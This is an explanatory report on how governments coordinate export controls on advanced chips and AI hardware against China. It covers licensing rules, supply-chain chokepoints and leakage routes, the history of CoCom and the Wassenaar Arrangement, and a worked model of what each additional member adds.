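# Coordinating export controls on chips and AI among governments: who should belong, and what each extra member gains and costs

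## What export controls restrict, and how controlled technology gets through

An export control forbids firms to send a listed item abroad, or to serve a listed customer there, without a licence from their government. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. It cannot do so alone for long, because other countries make some of the same goods, and many more buy them, resell them or run them in data centres. It has therefore pressed other governments to adopt matching rules. Some have done so only in part, some late and some not at all, and they disagree about how far to restrict China. Each government that joins can close off a route to China, but it also brings its own laws and exporters, and gains a say in what the group does next.

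### Licences and lists

Most of the goods at issue are dual-use, which in American law means they have civilian uses as well as uses related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement (Casey 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*). A chip that trains a translation program can also train a targeting program, so a government that wants to allow the first use and prevent the second has to look at individual sales.

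Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the American system, explains the steps in a guide for foreign firms, *What is a reexport?* The exporter first looks the item up in the control list, which describes the items that need a licence in technical terms. Each entry on the American list has a number and a reason for control, and a chart shows the countries to which that reason applies. The exporter then checks the buyer. The main American end-user list, the Entity List, names foreign companies, institutes and people, including the Chinese firm Huawei, who generally cannot receive American goods without a licence, even goods that are not on the control list. Finally, the exporter considers the purpose. Since October 2022, an item that otherwise needs no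 licence has needed one if it is bound for a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips.

American rules also apply to goods after they leave the country. They cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. A dealer in a third country who wants to sell an American AI chip to a buyer in Shanghai therefore needs permission from Washington, as well as any permission the local authorities require. The rules also cover some foreign-made products with American parts, usually when those parts make up more than 25% of the product's value. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination count towards the threshold. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

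Two governments with identical control lists can restrict exports very differently, because each decides which licence applications to approve. A government can also change its approval policy without changing its list. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait, that shipments to China will not exceed half of the shipments to users in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the goods. The exporter must also name any remote users with headquarters in China, Russia or six other places.

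A control is unilateral when one government applies it alone, and plurilateral when a limited group of more than two governments, chosen for the issue, agree on it. A multilateral regime is a standing arrangement with broad membership and common rules, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia. Casey points out that the use of these terms has changed. The Western embargo body of the Cold War was named the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), but today it would be called plurilateral because it was a closed group set up against the Soviet bloc. The American chip controls began as unilateral in 2022 and became partly plurilateral in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan also agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment.

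### Who holds each step of the supply chain

Governments can control AI hardware only because some steps in making it depend on very few firms. The supply chain is long, and the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more, according to an estimate by the consultancy Accenture cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

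Chipmaking starts with design software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. American firms such as Cadence lead in this software, and Washington has already used that lead to bargain with China. In May 2025 BIS told the software firms that they needed licences for sales to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

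Export controls also cover chipmaking equipment, the machines that make, test and package chips. The best-known are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The previous generation, immersion DUV machines, uses deep ultraviolet light and can still make advanced chips if the manufacturer exposes the same layer several times. American and Japanese firms make many of the other machines in a chip plant, and German firms supply the optics and lasers in ASML's most advanced models.

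AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data, and South Korean companies sell most of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix earned 50% of worldwide revenue from it, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to the rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). However, both South Korean companies also run plants in China.

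Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design most of the processors, but Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include both old and new generations of chips, so SMIC's share doesn't show how many AI chips it can make.

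After manufacture the chain spreads out, since any country with land, power and money can host the data centres where finished chips train and run AI models. A model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. BIS added the weights of certain advanced models to its control list in January 2025, then declined to enforce the rule, and removed the entry in November 2026. American policy at this end of the chain now mainly concerns who may use the chips.

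A chokepoint is an item that few suppliers make and that the target cannot soon replace. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are the clearest example, and high-bandwidth memory is a slightly weaker one. Neither is under American control. For this reason, Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China's progress substantially without the allies that produce memory and equipment.

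### How controlled technology gets through

Leakage is the part of the denied supply that reaches the target anyway. It takes several forms, and the form determines which country could stop it.

Backfill happens when a supplier outside the group sells what members no longer sell. For example, if American firms may no longer sell a certain etching machine to a Chinese plant, a Japanese competitor might take the order. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, telling a defence forum in December 2024 that Washington had to work with its allies so that China could not "just buy this stuff" from Japanese, Korean or European sellers instead. Only a supplier country, one whose firms make the item or an essential part of it, can end backfill, and it has to change its actual rules to do so. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding on equipment in 2023,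 but Dutch licensing did not cover older immersion DUV machines until September 2024. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a commentary in favour of tighter controls, reports that Chinese firms stocked up on them in the meantime. When backfill is complete, the exporters who obey lose the sale and the buyer still gets the machine, though the control is not worthless, since, as Casey notes, fewer sellers can mean a higher price.

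Even without a rival supplier, the target can get a member's own goods by diversion, through another country or a false buyer. For example, a trading company orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and ships them on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Democrats in the House of Representatives were seeking records on an investigation of suspected chip diversion in Singapore involving Nvidia. In the same month BIS, citing the risk of diversion, began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. The countries that matter for stopping diversion are transit countries, through which traders resell controlled goods or ship them onward. They may make no chips, but they can contribute customs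 checks, company records and permission for inspectors to visit the supposed user. American officials depend heavily on that permission and penalise companies when governments withhold it. Under a policy of October 2022, if a government holds up an inspection for 60 days, BIS puts the company concerned on a warning list, and after a further 60 days of obstruction it can begin to treat the company as a listed entity.

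The third route is remote access. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train its model over the internet, while the chips stay in the country they were licensed for. To stop this, the host country would have to make data centre operators check who their customers are and limit what they sell to some of them. The United States has tried to reach the operators directly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will serve a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other states under American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance,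 the official score for a chip's computing speed. That is roughly 570 chips just under the January rule's line for case-by-case review, 21,000 points a chip, and a small installation by the standards of AI companies. Enforcing any such threshold requires finding out which customers are using which machines, and the host government is best placed to compel operators to disclose this.

Finally, China needs spare parts, software and visits from the makers' engineers to keep running the chipmaking machines it already owns. A control on new sales doesn't restrict these unless it names them. The American rules of October 2022 did so in part, by requiring a licence for Americans who support advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants. Most allied governments have no equivalent power over services, CSIS found, so Dutch or Japanese engineers could continue work that Americans had to stop. Closing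 this route also requires action by the country where the machine's maker and its parts suppliers are based. A bill before Congress in 2026, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government opposes the bill.

A country can play more than one of these roles. South Korea makes memory chips and could also resell American equipment, and Singapore and Malaysia can be both transit and host countries. Their governments may be willing to help in one role but not the other.

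Some advanced technology reaches China by routes that no additional member could close. When BIS restricted Nvidia's leading chips in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed at which they exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. These sales were legal until the rules changed a year later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. Another member could not have prevented them, because the US rule itself allowed them. Nor could another member prevent Chinese firms from buying in the months between the first rumour of a control and its entry into force, when the delay is Washington's own. A Chinese firm that is on no list can also buy equipment and pass it to a listed firm inside China, where foreign inspectors have had trouble checking.

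### The aims of the controls on China, and the main objection

The official reasons for the October 2022 rules were military. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make such chips. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced chips.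 The Trump administration's decision to consider H200 sales is hard to reconcile with that aim, although BIS defends the decision, too, as a way to preserve American technological superiority. The difference between the military aim and the broader one matters to any group of governments, because a partner that would gladly deny chips to a weapons laboratory has not necessarily agreed to hold back a whole country's computing industry.

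The main objection is that the controls speed up the development of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* sets out the critics' usual reasoning. Chinese AI chip designers could not win customers at home because Nvidia and AMD had better products, and could not improve their products without customers. By shutting out the American firms, critics argue, Washington gives the Chinese ones the revenue and scale they lacked.

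Supporters reply that China was going to do this anyway. In 2014 its government adopted a plan to build a world-leading industry at every step of the chip supply chain by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service notes that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms become able to replace them. On this view, continued sales would fill gaps in China's industry only until Chinese firms could fill them.

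The evidence does not settle the matter. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, against 11.5% for the world's ten largest contract chipmakers, but these figures don't separate the effect of the controls from the effects of Chinese subsidies and worldwide demand for chips. In an older case, the US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls on satellites had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build space industries that then competed with the American one, though some analysts dispute this. A study of India's space programme, which Casey cites, found that a determined target can reach a basic capability in fifteen to twenty years. A delay that long can help a government stay ahead during a particular period, but it would not meet the aim of permanently denying India the capability.

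Substitution also differs from leakage because it happens inside the target country, where no new member can stop it. Adding equipment suppliers to the group both hinders and encourages substitution. It denies Chinese chipmakers the machines they need to replace Nvidia's chips, but it also gives Chinese toolmakers such as Naura customers who would otherwise have bought from the Netherlands or Japan. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the machine is to copy, and lithography machines have so far been very hard to copy.

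## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: how a common list is agreed and applied

Governments have used two bodies to agree on which dual-use goods to restrict: CoCom, from 1949 to 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996. In both, an item could go onto the common list only if every member agreed. CoCom also required every member's consent before any of them sold a listed item to the Soviet bloc, whereas each Wassenaar member decides on its own sales.

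### CoCom's rules

CoCom was a closed group of American allies that included most of NATO, Japan and eventually Australia, and it had 17 members when it ended. It had no founding treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that draws lessons from CoCom for the current controls on China, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Casey notes that members also hid most of CoCom's work from the public because some expected criticism at home.

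Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate the lists. The dual-use goods they agreed to restrict included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, dealt with exports to China.

The pressure to add items to CoCom's list came largely from the United States. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that the know-how for designing and making a product mattered more than the product itself. The department then listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, including software, sensors and computer networking, and American officials tried to get CoCom to adopt similar controls. Because civilian and military products draw on the same know-how, this made it much harder to confine the embargo to military goods. Bucy's report even favoured controls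 on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials urged their partners to tighten controls on personal computers. The Defense Department still insisted on these controls in the 1980s, although, as the *Economist* remarked, anybody could buy the machines "at a thousand different places".

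The other CoCom members had agreed, some of them reluctantly, to deny the Soviet Union military technology, but they objected when the United States used trade to reward or punish Soviet behaviour. Officials in the Carter administration, for example, wanted to restrict oil and gas exploration equipment that CoCom allowed. The common list was therefore a minimum, and the United States sometimes went beyond it.

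The list that CoCom delegates agreed on in Paris had no legal force of its own, so each government had to write it into its own regulations and police its own exporters. A firm that wanted to sell a listed machine to a Soviet buyer applied to its government for a licence. If the government was willing to grant one, it asked the other members for an exception and had to show either that the item had lost its military significance or that military use was unlikely. Every member had to consent, so a single objection could stop the sale.

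CoCom had no penalties for a government that skipped this procedure. Only a firm's own government could prosecute it under CoCom's rules. If that government had approved the sale, the other members could only complain or apply pressure by other means. One such means was the US Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods.

### Exceptions and violations

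CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. As relations between the superpowers eased in the 1970s, the number of exceptions rose into the thousands each year. The United States was among the governments requesting them. The Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too. Exceptions required unanimous consent, but a government with its own requests pending had little reason to object to anyone else's, which may help to explain why so many were approved.

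Some sales never went to the committee. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned one, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom's rules prohibited. The Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987, and the investigation that followed led to the two firms.

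Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. It changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well."

The Toshiba case had the same effect as backfill, except that the rival supplier belonged to the group. A member that breaks the rules can do more damage this way than an outsider that never accepted them, because the other members joined on the understanding that their competitors would face the same restrictions.

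The Soviet Union also obtained much Western technology by espionage. In 1963 the KGB set up a department, Directorate T, to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents around the world stealing technology. About sixty of them worked from the consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred from the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed customs officials, created dummy companies and placed people inside Western firms. John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services, which collected some of it openly.

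### How far CoCom held the Soviet Union back

Official estimates of CoCom's effect are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Using papers supplied by a Soviet defector, the department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. If the later figures are right and both estimates measured the same thing, the lead in 1978 was well above Mountain's estimate.

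There are other reasons to be cautious about the later calculation. It came from a department that favoured strict controls and had an interest in showing how much harm poor enforcement did. It also estimates the damage done by leakage, not how long the lead would have been without CoCom, which we would need to know to judge whether the embargo worked.

There is a reasonable case that the embargo hindered the Soviets. Philip Hanson's study of how they acquired Western technology, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the authoritative one, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed their progress. Even McMahon's 75% gives this view some support, because it means that the Soviets had to use spies and front companies to get much of what an ordinary customer could have ordered from the manufacturer, presumably with instructions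 and spare parts.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* itself puts more weight on the weakness of the Soviet economy. On this account, the Soviets had fairly good access to Western technology but used it badly. Factory managers had little to gain from risking a new process, and the military sector, which had the best engineers, passed little on to civilian industry. Hanson found that importing Western chemical plants made the Soviets more dependent on the West, with few signs that the know-how was spreading. The managers of one plant made its British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns. The historian Chris Miller similarly argues that by the time Soviet engineers had fully copied a Western plant, the West had moved on.

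Both explanations can be right, and they partly depend on each other. A country that cannot learn to make a machine has to keep buying or stealing the next version, so controls that make it harder to get hurt that country more. Chinese firms are much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, so CoCom's rules would probably achieve less against China, except perhaps on lithography machines.

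### Wassenaar's rules

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two years later they and other states, 33 in all, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. It is one of four multilateral regimes for export controls. The other three deal with nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles, while Wassenaar covers conventional arms and dual-use goods more generally. In the 1990s most members had states such as North Korea and Iran in mind, but the arrangement names no target, and its members formally agreed to prevent any "destabilising" build-up of arms.

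Any state that meets the criteria may apply, and existing members decide by consensus whether to admit it. The 42 members now include every EU state except Cyprus, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but also Russia, Ukraine, India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa. This membership has gaps that matter for controlling AI chips. Taiwan, which manufactures most of the processors, does not belong, and neither do Singapore and Malaysia, which host data centres and resell chips. Some non-members follow the list anyway. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the countries that have adopted similar controls.

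China is also outside the arrangement. It applied to join in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on the spread of weapons, the application stalled, and Beijing lost interest. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that people in China regard the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and that it has helped drive the country's pursuit of self-reliance in defence technology. As a member, China could veto any later addition to the list, including chipmaking equipment. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) nevertheless suggested in June 2026 that members review its application. They hope that involving China more closely would encourage it to give up national controls that go beyond the agreed lists, such as those it has used to restrict critical minerals.

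The members' experts discuss the technical details of a proposal to add or remove an item before it goes to the plenary, which normally meets once a year, in Vienna in December. Adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. It lists no changes on chips or quantum computers.

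As with CoCom, a change to the list must then become national law, which takes time even when nobody objects. The plenary approved that year's changes on 3–4 December 2025. In the EU, the Commission amends the dual-use list by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. The Commission announced its update on 14 September 2026. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), it took effect on 20 November, nearly a year after the plenary. Britain was slightly slower. Its government put regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

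Wassenaar differs most from CoCom in how members license exports of listed items. Each member decides the licence applications it receives alone, whoever the buyer is. It does not have to consult the other members, and they cannot stop the sale. The arrangement calls for members to exchange information about their transfers but does not oblige them to refuse any.

A member can therefore hardly violate Wassenaar at all, and there is no procedure for expelling one. CSIS points out that removing Russia would require the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Russia has good reasons to stay, since membership lets it keep the arrangement from being turned against it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Russia has used the information members share for intelligence gathering.

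### How members got round a veto on quantum computers

Governments want to control quantum computers partly because a sufficiently powerful one could break much of the encryption now in use. The attempt to add them to the Wassenaar list came at a bad time. The pandemic had prevented the plenary from meeting since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), and when it met again on 30 November 2022, Russia had been waging its full-scale war on Ukraine for nine months. Members have discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but since 2022 they have failed to agree on several major additions.

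Western governments and analysts mostly blame Russia for the slow pace of changes to the control lists. The early evidence was second-hand. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) stated only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked controls on emerging technologies, and relied chiefly on US Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, an American export control specialist. By September 2025 the Commission was itself blaming "the behaviour of Russia" for how few changes the regimes had made in 2024, in the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Russia is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Bromley and Maletta observe that additions to the lists were often slow even without a Russian veto.

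A veto in Vienna also constrained the EU. Under Article 17 of its dual-use regulation, the Commission may amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty, so it had almost no power to add an item on its own initiative. If Russia blocked an entry at Wassenaar, it also blocked the simplest way to control that item across the EU.

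Individual governments could still impose their own controls, and many did in 2024. France introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February, followed by Britain in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and the United States and Japan in September, according to CSIS's chronology. The American rule exempted countries with matching controls from some licence requirements. Japan said its measures were meant to "supplement" Wassenaar. Norway, which acted in October, stressed that such controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt the same ones. However, CSIS's chronology has no entry for India, Turkey or South Africa, which suggests that a good part of the membership had not adopted these controls.

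Inside the EU, national lists also created a loophole. Goods move freely between member states, so an exporter could in principle send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and ship it to the final buyer from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned of this in 2024. Articles 9 and 10 of the regulation partly address the problem. A government notifies the Commission of its national list, the Commission publishes a compilation, and other governments may then require licences for the same items. But they do not have to, and the Commission judged in its white paper that the mechanism was unlikely to produce uniform controls. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden were among the states that had adopted their own lists, which may differ in wording,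 legal form and coverage.

Exporters disliked the patchwork as well. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, asked governments to implement the controls they had discussed at Wassenaar, even if Russia vetoed them. A firm that already faces a control at home has good reason to want its foreign competitors to face it too.

In May 2024 EU ministers discussed new legislation that would let the Union adopt controls a veto had blocked. In the end the Commission managed with the law it had. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission took the view that Article 17 covers such commitments even if Wassenaar has not yet put the items on its list. In other words, what counted was that the EU's own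 members had promised to control the items, and Russia could not veto that promise. (Cyprus accepted the commitments too, although it does not belong to Wassenaar.)

The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, and it took effect on 15 November. For the first time, the EU's common list included items that the regimes had not agreed. These items have their own numbers, the 500 series, to distinguish them from regime entries. Britain adopted similar entries from 16 December, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

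Uniform EU controls arrived by this route 21 months after the French ones and almost three years after the 2022 plenary, about as long as a slow addition to the Wassenaar list would have taken. But much of that time went on finding a legal basis, which the Commission could use again in 2026. The November 2026 update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update again rested partly on commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar.

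### What Wassenaar still does

Members can adopt controls without Wassenaar's approval, but they still have a reason to keep it. According to Bromley and Maletta, the national and EU controls on quantum computers and chips grew out of discussions in the arrangement. A control list entry has to describe a machine precisely enough for a customs officer or an exporter to recognise it, and loosely enough that the maker cannot escape the control with a small change. Drafting one takes engineers and licensing officials from several countries, and Wassenaar already brings them together. If Russia vetoes the formal adoption of their text, governments can still use it in their own controls.

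The existing list also matters well beyond Wassenaar's members. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, called the lists a "public good" in August 2026, and reported regular discussions with 45 partner countries in his *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026). Molnár has an interest in defending the arrangement, but its critics largely accept this point. CSIS, which considers Wassenaar ineffective, still describes its lists as the de facto international standard and warns that dissolving it could undermine national laws that rely on them.

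No proposal to replace Wassenaar has got far. European governments in particular have worried that a new body would openly target China, which could damage their trade and investment there. But under Wassenaar, governments that copy a draft into national law at different times and in different words lose some of the uniformity that makes a common list useful, and the remaining members are not committed to following them.

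Besides the Russian veto, the arrangement now has to deal with reduced US participation. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments. In some ways this is harder to work around than the veto. The other members can adopt a text that Russia has rejected, but they cannot easily replace American officials at the meetings where experts write it, because the United States is one of the largest suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment. South Korea chairs the arrangement in 2026, and the next plenary, which will mark its thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December.

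## When another member reduces leakage: a worked model

CoCom and Wassenaar gave every member a veto, so it matters whether a new member would stop enough leakage to justify its veto. How much it would stop depends on what the country sells, who else sells it and who has already joined. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. It does not estimate the effect of any actual control.

Net denial is the part of its former supply that the target really loses:

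net denial = sales that members withhold − backfill − diversion

Backfill cannot exceed what members withhold, and it cannot exceed outsiders' spare capacity.

### Four suppliers

Suppose countries A, B, C and D sell 50, 30, 15 and 5 machines a year to the target. The machines are interchangeable. Any supplier outside the group can raise its output by 60% and sell all the extra to the target. For now there is no diversion.

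If A acts alone, it withholds 50 machines. The other three sell 50 in total, so they can add 30, and the target is left 20 short. If B joins, the two withhold 80. C and D sell 20 and can add 12, which leaves the target 68 short.

| Members | Withheld | Backfill | Net denial | Gain from the newest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A, B | 80 | 12 | 68 | 48 |
| A, B, C | 95 | 3 | 92 | 24 |
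| A, B, C, D | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8 |

B sells less than A but adds more than twice as much. When it joins, it withholds its own 30 machines and also stops selling the 18 extra machines that were replacing A's. The same two effects occur on a smaller scale when C and D join, so each adds 1.6 times its sales.

A's contribution looks small because A acted first, when everyone else was free to backfill. If members account for W of the 100 machines, outsiders can add 0.6 × (100 − W), and net denial is 1.6W − 60, or zero if that is negative. A group therefore achieves nothing until it has more than 37.5% of sales. If B had acted first, the other three could have replaced all 30 of its machines, and A would then have added 68 by joining second. Because the gains in the table depend on who is already in the group, they would be a poor guide to how much credit each country deserves.

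In 2018, Congress wrote into the U.S. Code a policy statement that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) provides some evidence on how far outsiders expand. It uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare sales to China of the semiconductor goods that the United States restricted with sales of the same goods elsewhere, and with sales of unrestricted semiconductor goods to China. After the American controls, the EU and five Asian exporters sold China about 66% more chipmaking equipment than the comparison would predict, or roughly $11.45 billion more than their earlier annual average. EU exports rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. The increase became clear after about eight months.

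This increase cannot all be treated as backfill. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so other suppliers had little to replace overall. Chinese firms were also reportedly stocking up before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, and the customs categories don't separate advanced machines from older ones. A stricter version of the estimate gives an increase of about 37%. Still, the study suggests that suppliers outside a control can sell much more to the target within a year or so, and B's high value in the example depends on that assumption.

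Outsiders can also backfill without any idle factories. B can divert machines from its other customers to the target, and A can supply those customers instead. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models sanctions with this kind of reshuffling. The model holds prices fixed and caps each supplier's sales at their previous level, yet part of the trade that a sanction displaces still moves to new partners. The 60% in the example should therefore include sales that outsiders can redirect. That share could be much higher for a standard product with many buyers.

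### Diversion and the transit country

Now suppose 10% of whatever members withhold reaches the target through a transit country, T. Net denial falls to 15 with A alone, 60 with A and B, 82.5 with A, B and C, and 90 with all four. Adding suppliers eventually eliminates backfill, but diversion rises from 5 machines to 10 because there are more withheld machines to divert. If T joins the four suppliers and stops the trade, net denial reaches 100.

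Whether T adds more than another supplier depends on which countries already belong. When only A and B belong, T would add 8 and C would add 22.5. Once C has joined, T would add 9.5 and D only 7.5, so the group should recruit T before D. This assumes that traders cannot move to another transit country. If they could move half the traffic, T would add half as much.

The fixed 10% is the least realistic part of the example, since people divert goods for profit and the profit changes with the controls. Wang (2025), in *Coalition Formation in Coercive Trade*, models the decision. One group of countries restricts a good, another keeps selling it, and the two compete to supply the target. The restrictions raise the first group's costs, so the price in the target country rises above the world price. A small country can then import the good at the world price and resell it to the target. Leaving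 out some detail, its expected profit per unit is

(1 − chance of detection) × (price in the target − cost of buying and moving the good)

The chance of detection rises with the amount the country re-exports relative to its own consumption. Wang assumes the good is identical whoever makes it and that the reseller is too small to affect prices.

In this model, stronger enforcement against the reseller always reduces re-exports. Tighter controls on the target have an uncertain effect because they widen the price gap that makes reselling attractive. Re-exports fall if the risk of detection responds strongly to what the reseller does, and rise if it responds weakly. In the four-supplier example, D's entry might raise the diversion rate from 10% to 14%. Net denial would then be 86, and D would add 3.5 instead of 7.5.

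This strengthens the case for recruiting transit countries by the time the last suppliers join, if not before. It also affects which ones to approach, because re-exports are easier to hide in a country with a large legitimate market for the controlled goods than in one that uses few of them, where a surge in imports stands out. By that reasoning, Singapore or Malaysia, which have many data centres, would be worth more effort than a country with hardly any.

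### Sole suppliers and necessary steps

If A sold all 100 machines, its control alone would deny all 100, and no other supplier could add anything. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is roughly in this position. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier, so the Netherlands is the member that matters. An American ban on American sales of these machines would deny nothing, because no American firm makes them, though the United States can try to reach ASML through its rules on American parts and technology.

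The four suppliers' machines are substitutes, since the target can use one in place of another, but machines for different steps of chipmaking are mostly complements. A plant needs both lithography and etching, and extra etching machines cannot replace missing lithography machines. The step with the least capacity limits the plant's output.

Suppose a group has denied the target 68% of its lithography machines and 20% of its etching machines, and the plant needs both in fixed proportions. Output falls by 68%, because lithography machines are the scarcer input. A new member that raises the denial of etching machines to 60% doesn't reduce output further, while one that raises the denial of lithography machines to 92% cuts it by another 24 points. If the group could deny lithography machines completely, output would fall to zero even without controls on etching machines.

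Controls on a second step are still useful as insurance. If two complete controls each had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, both would fail only one time in 25. A second control also helps because chipmaking steps are not perfect complements. For example, older lithography machines can partly replace extreme ultraviolet ones, so a control on one step may leave an expensive way around it.

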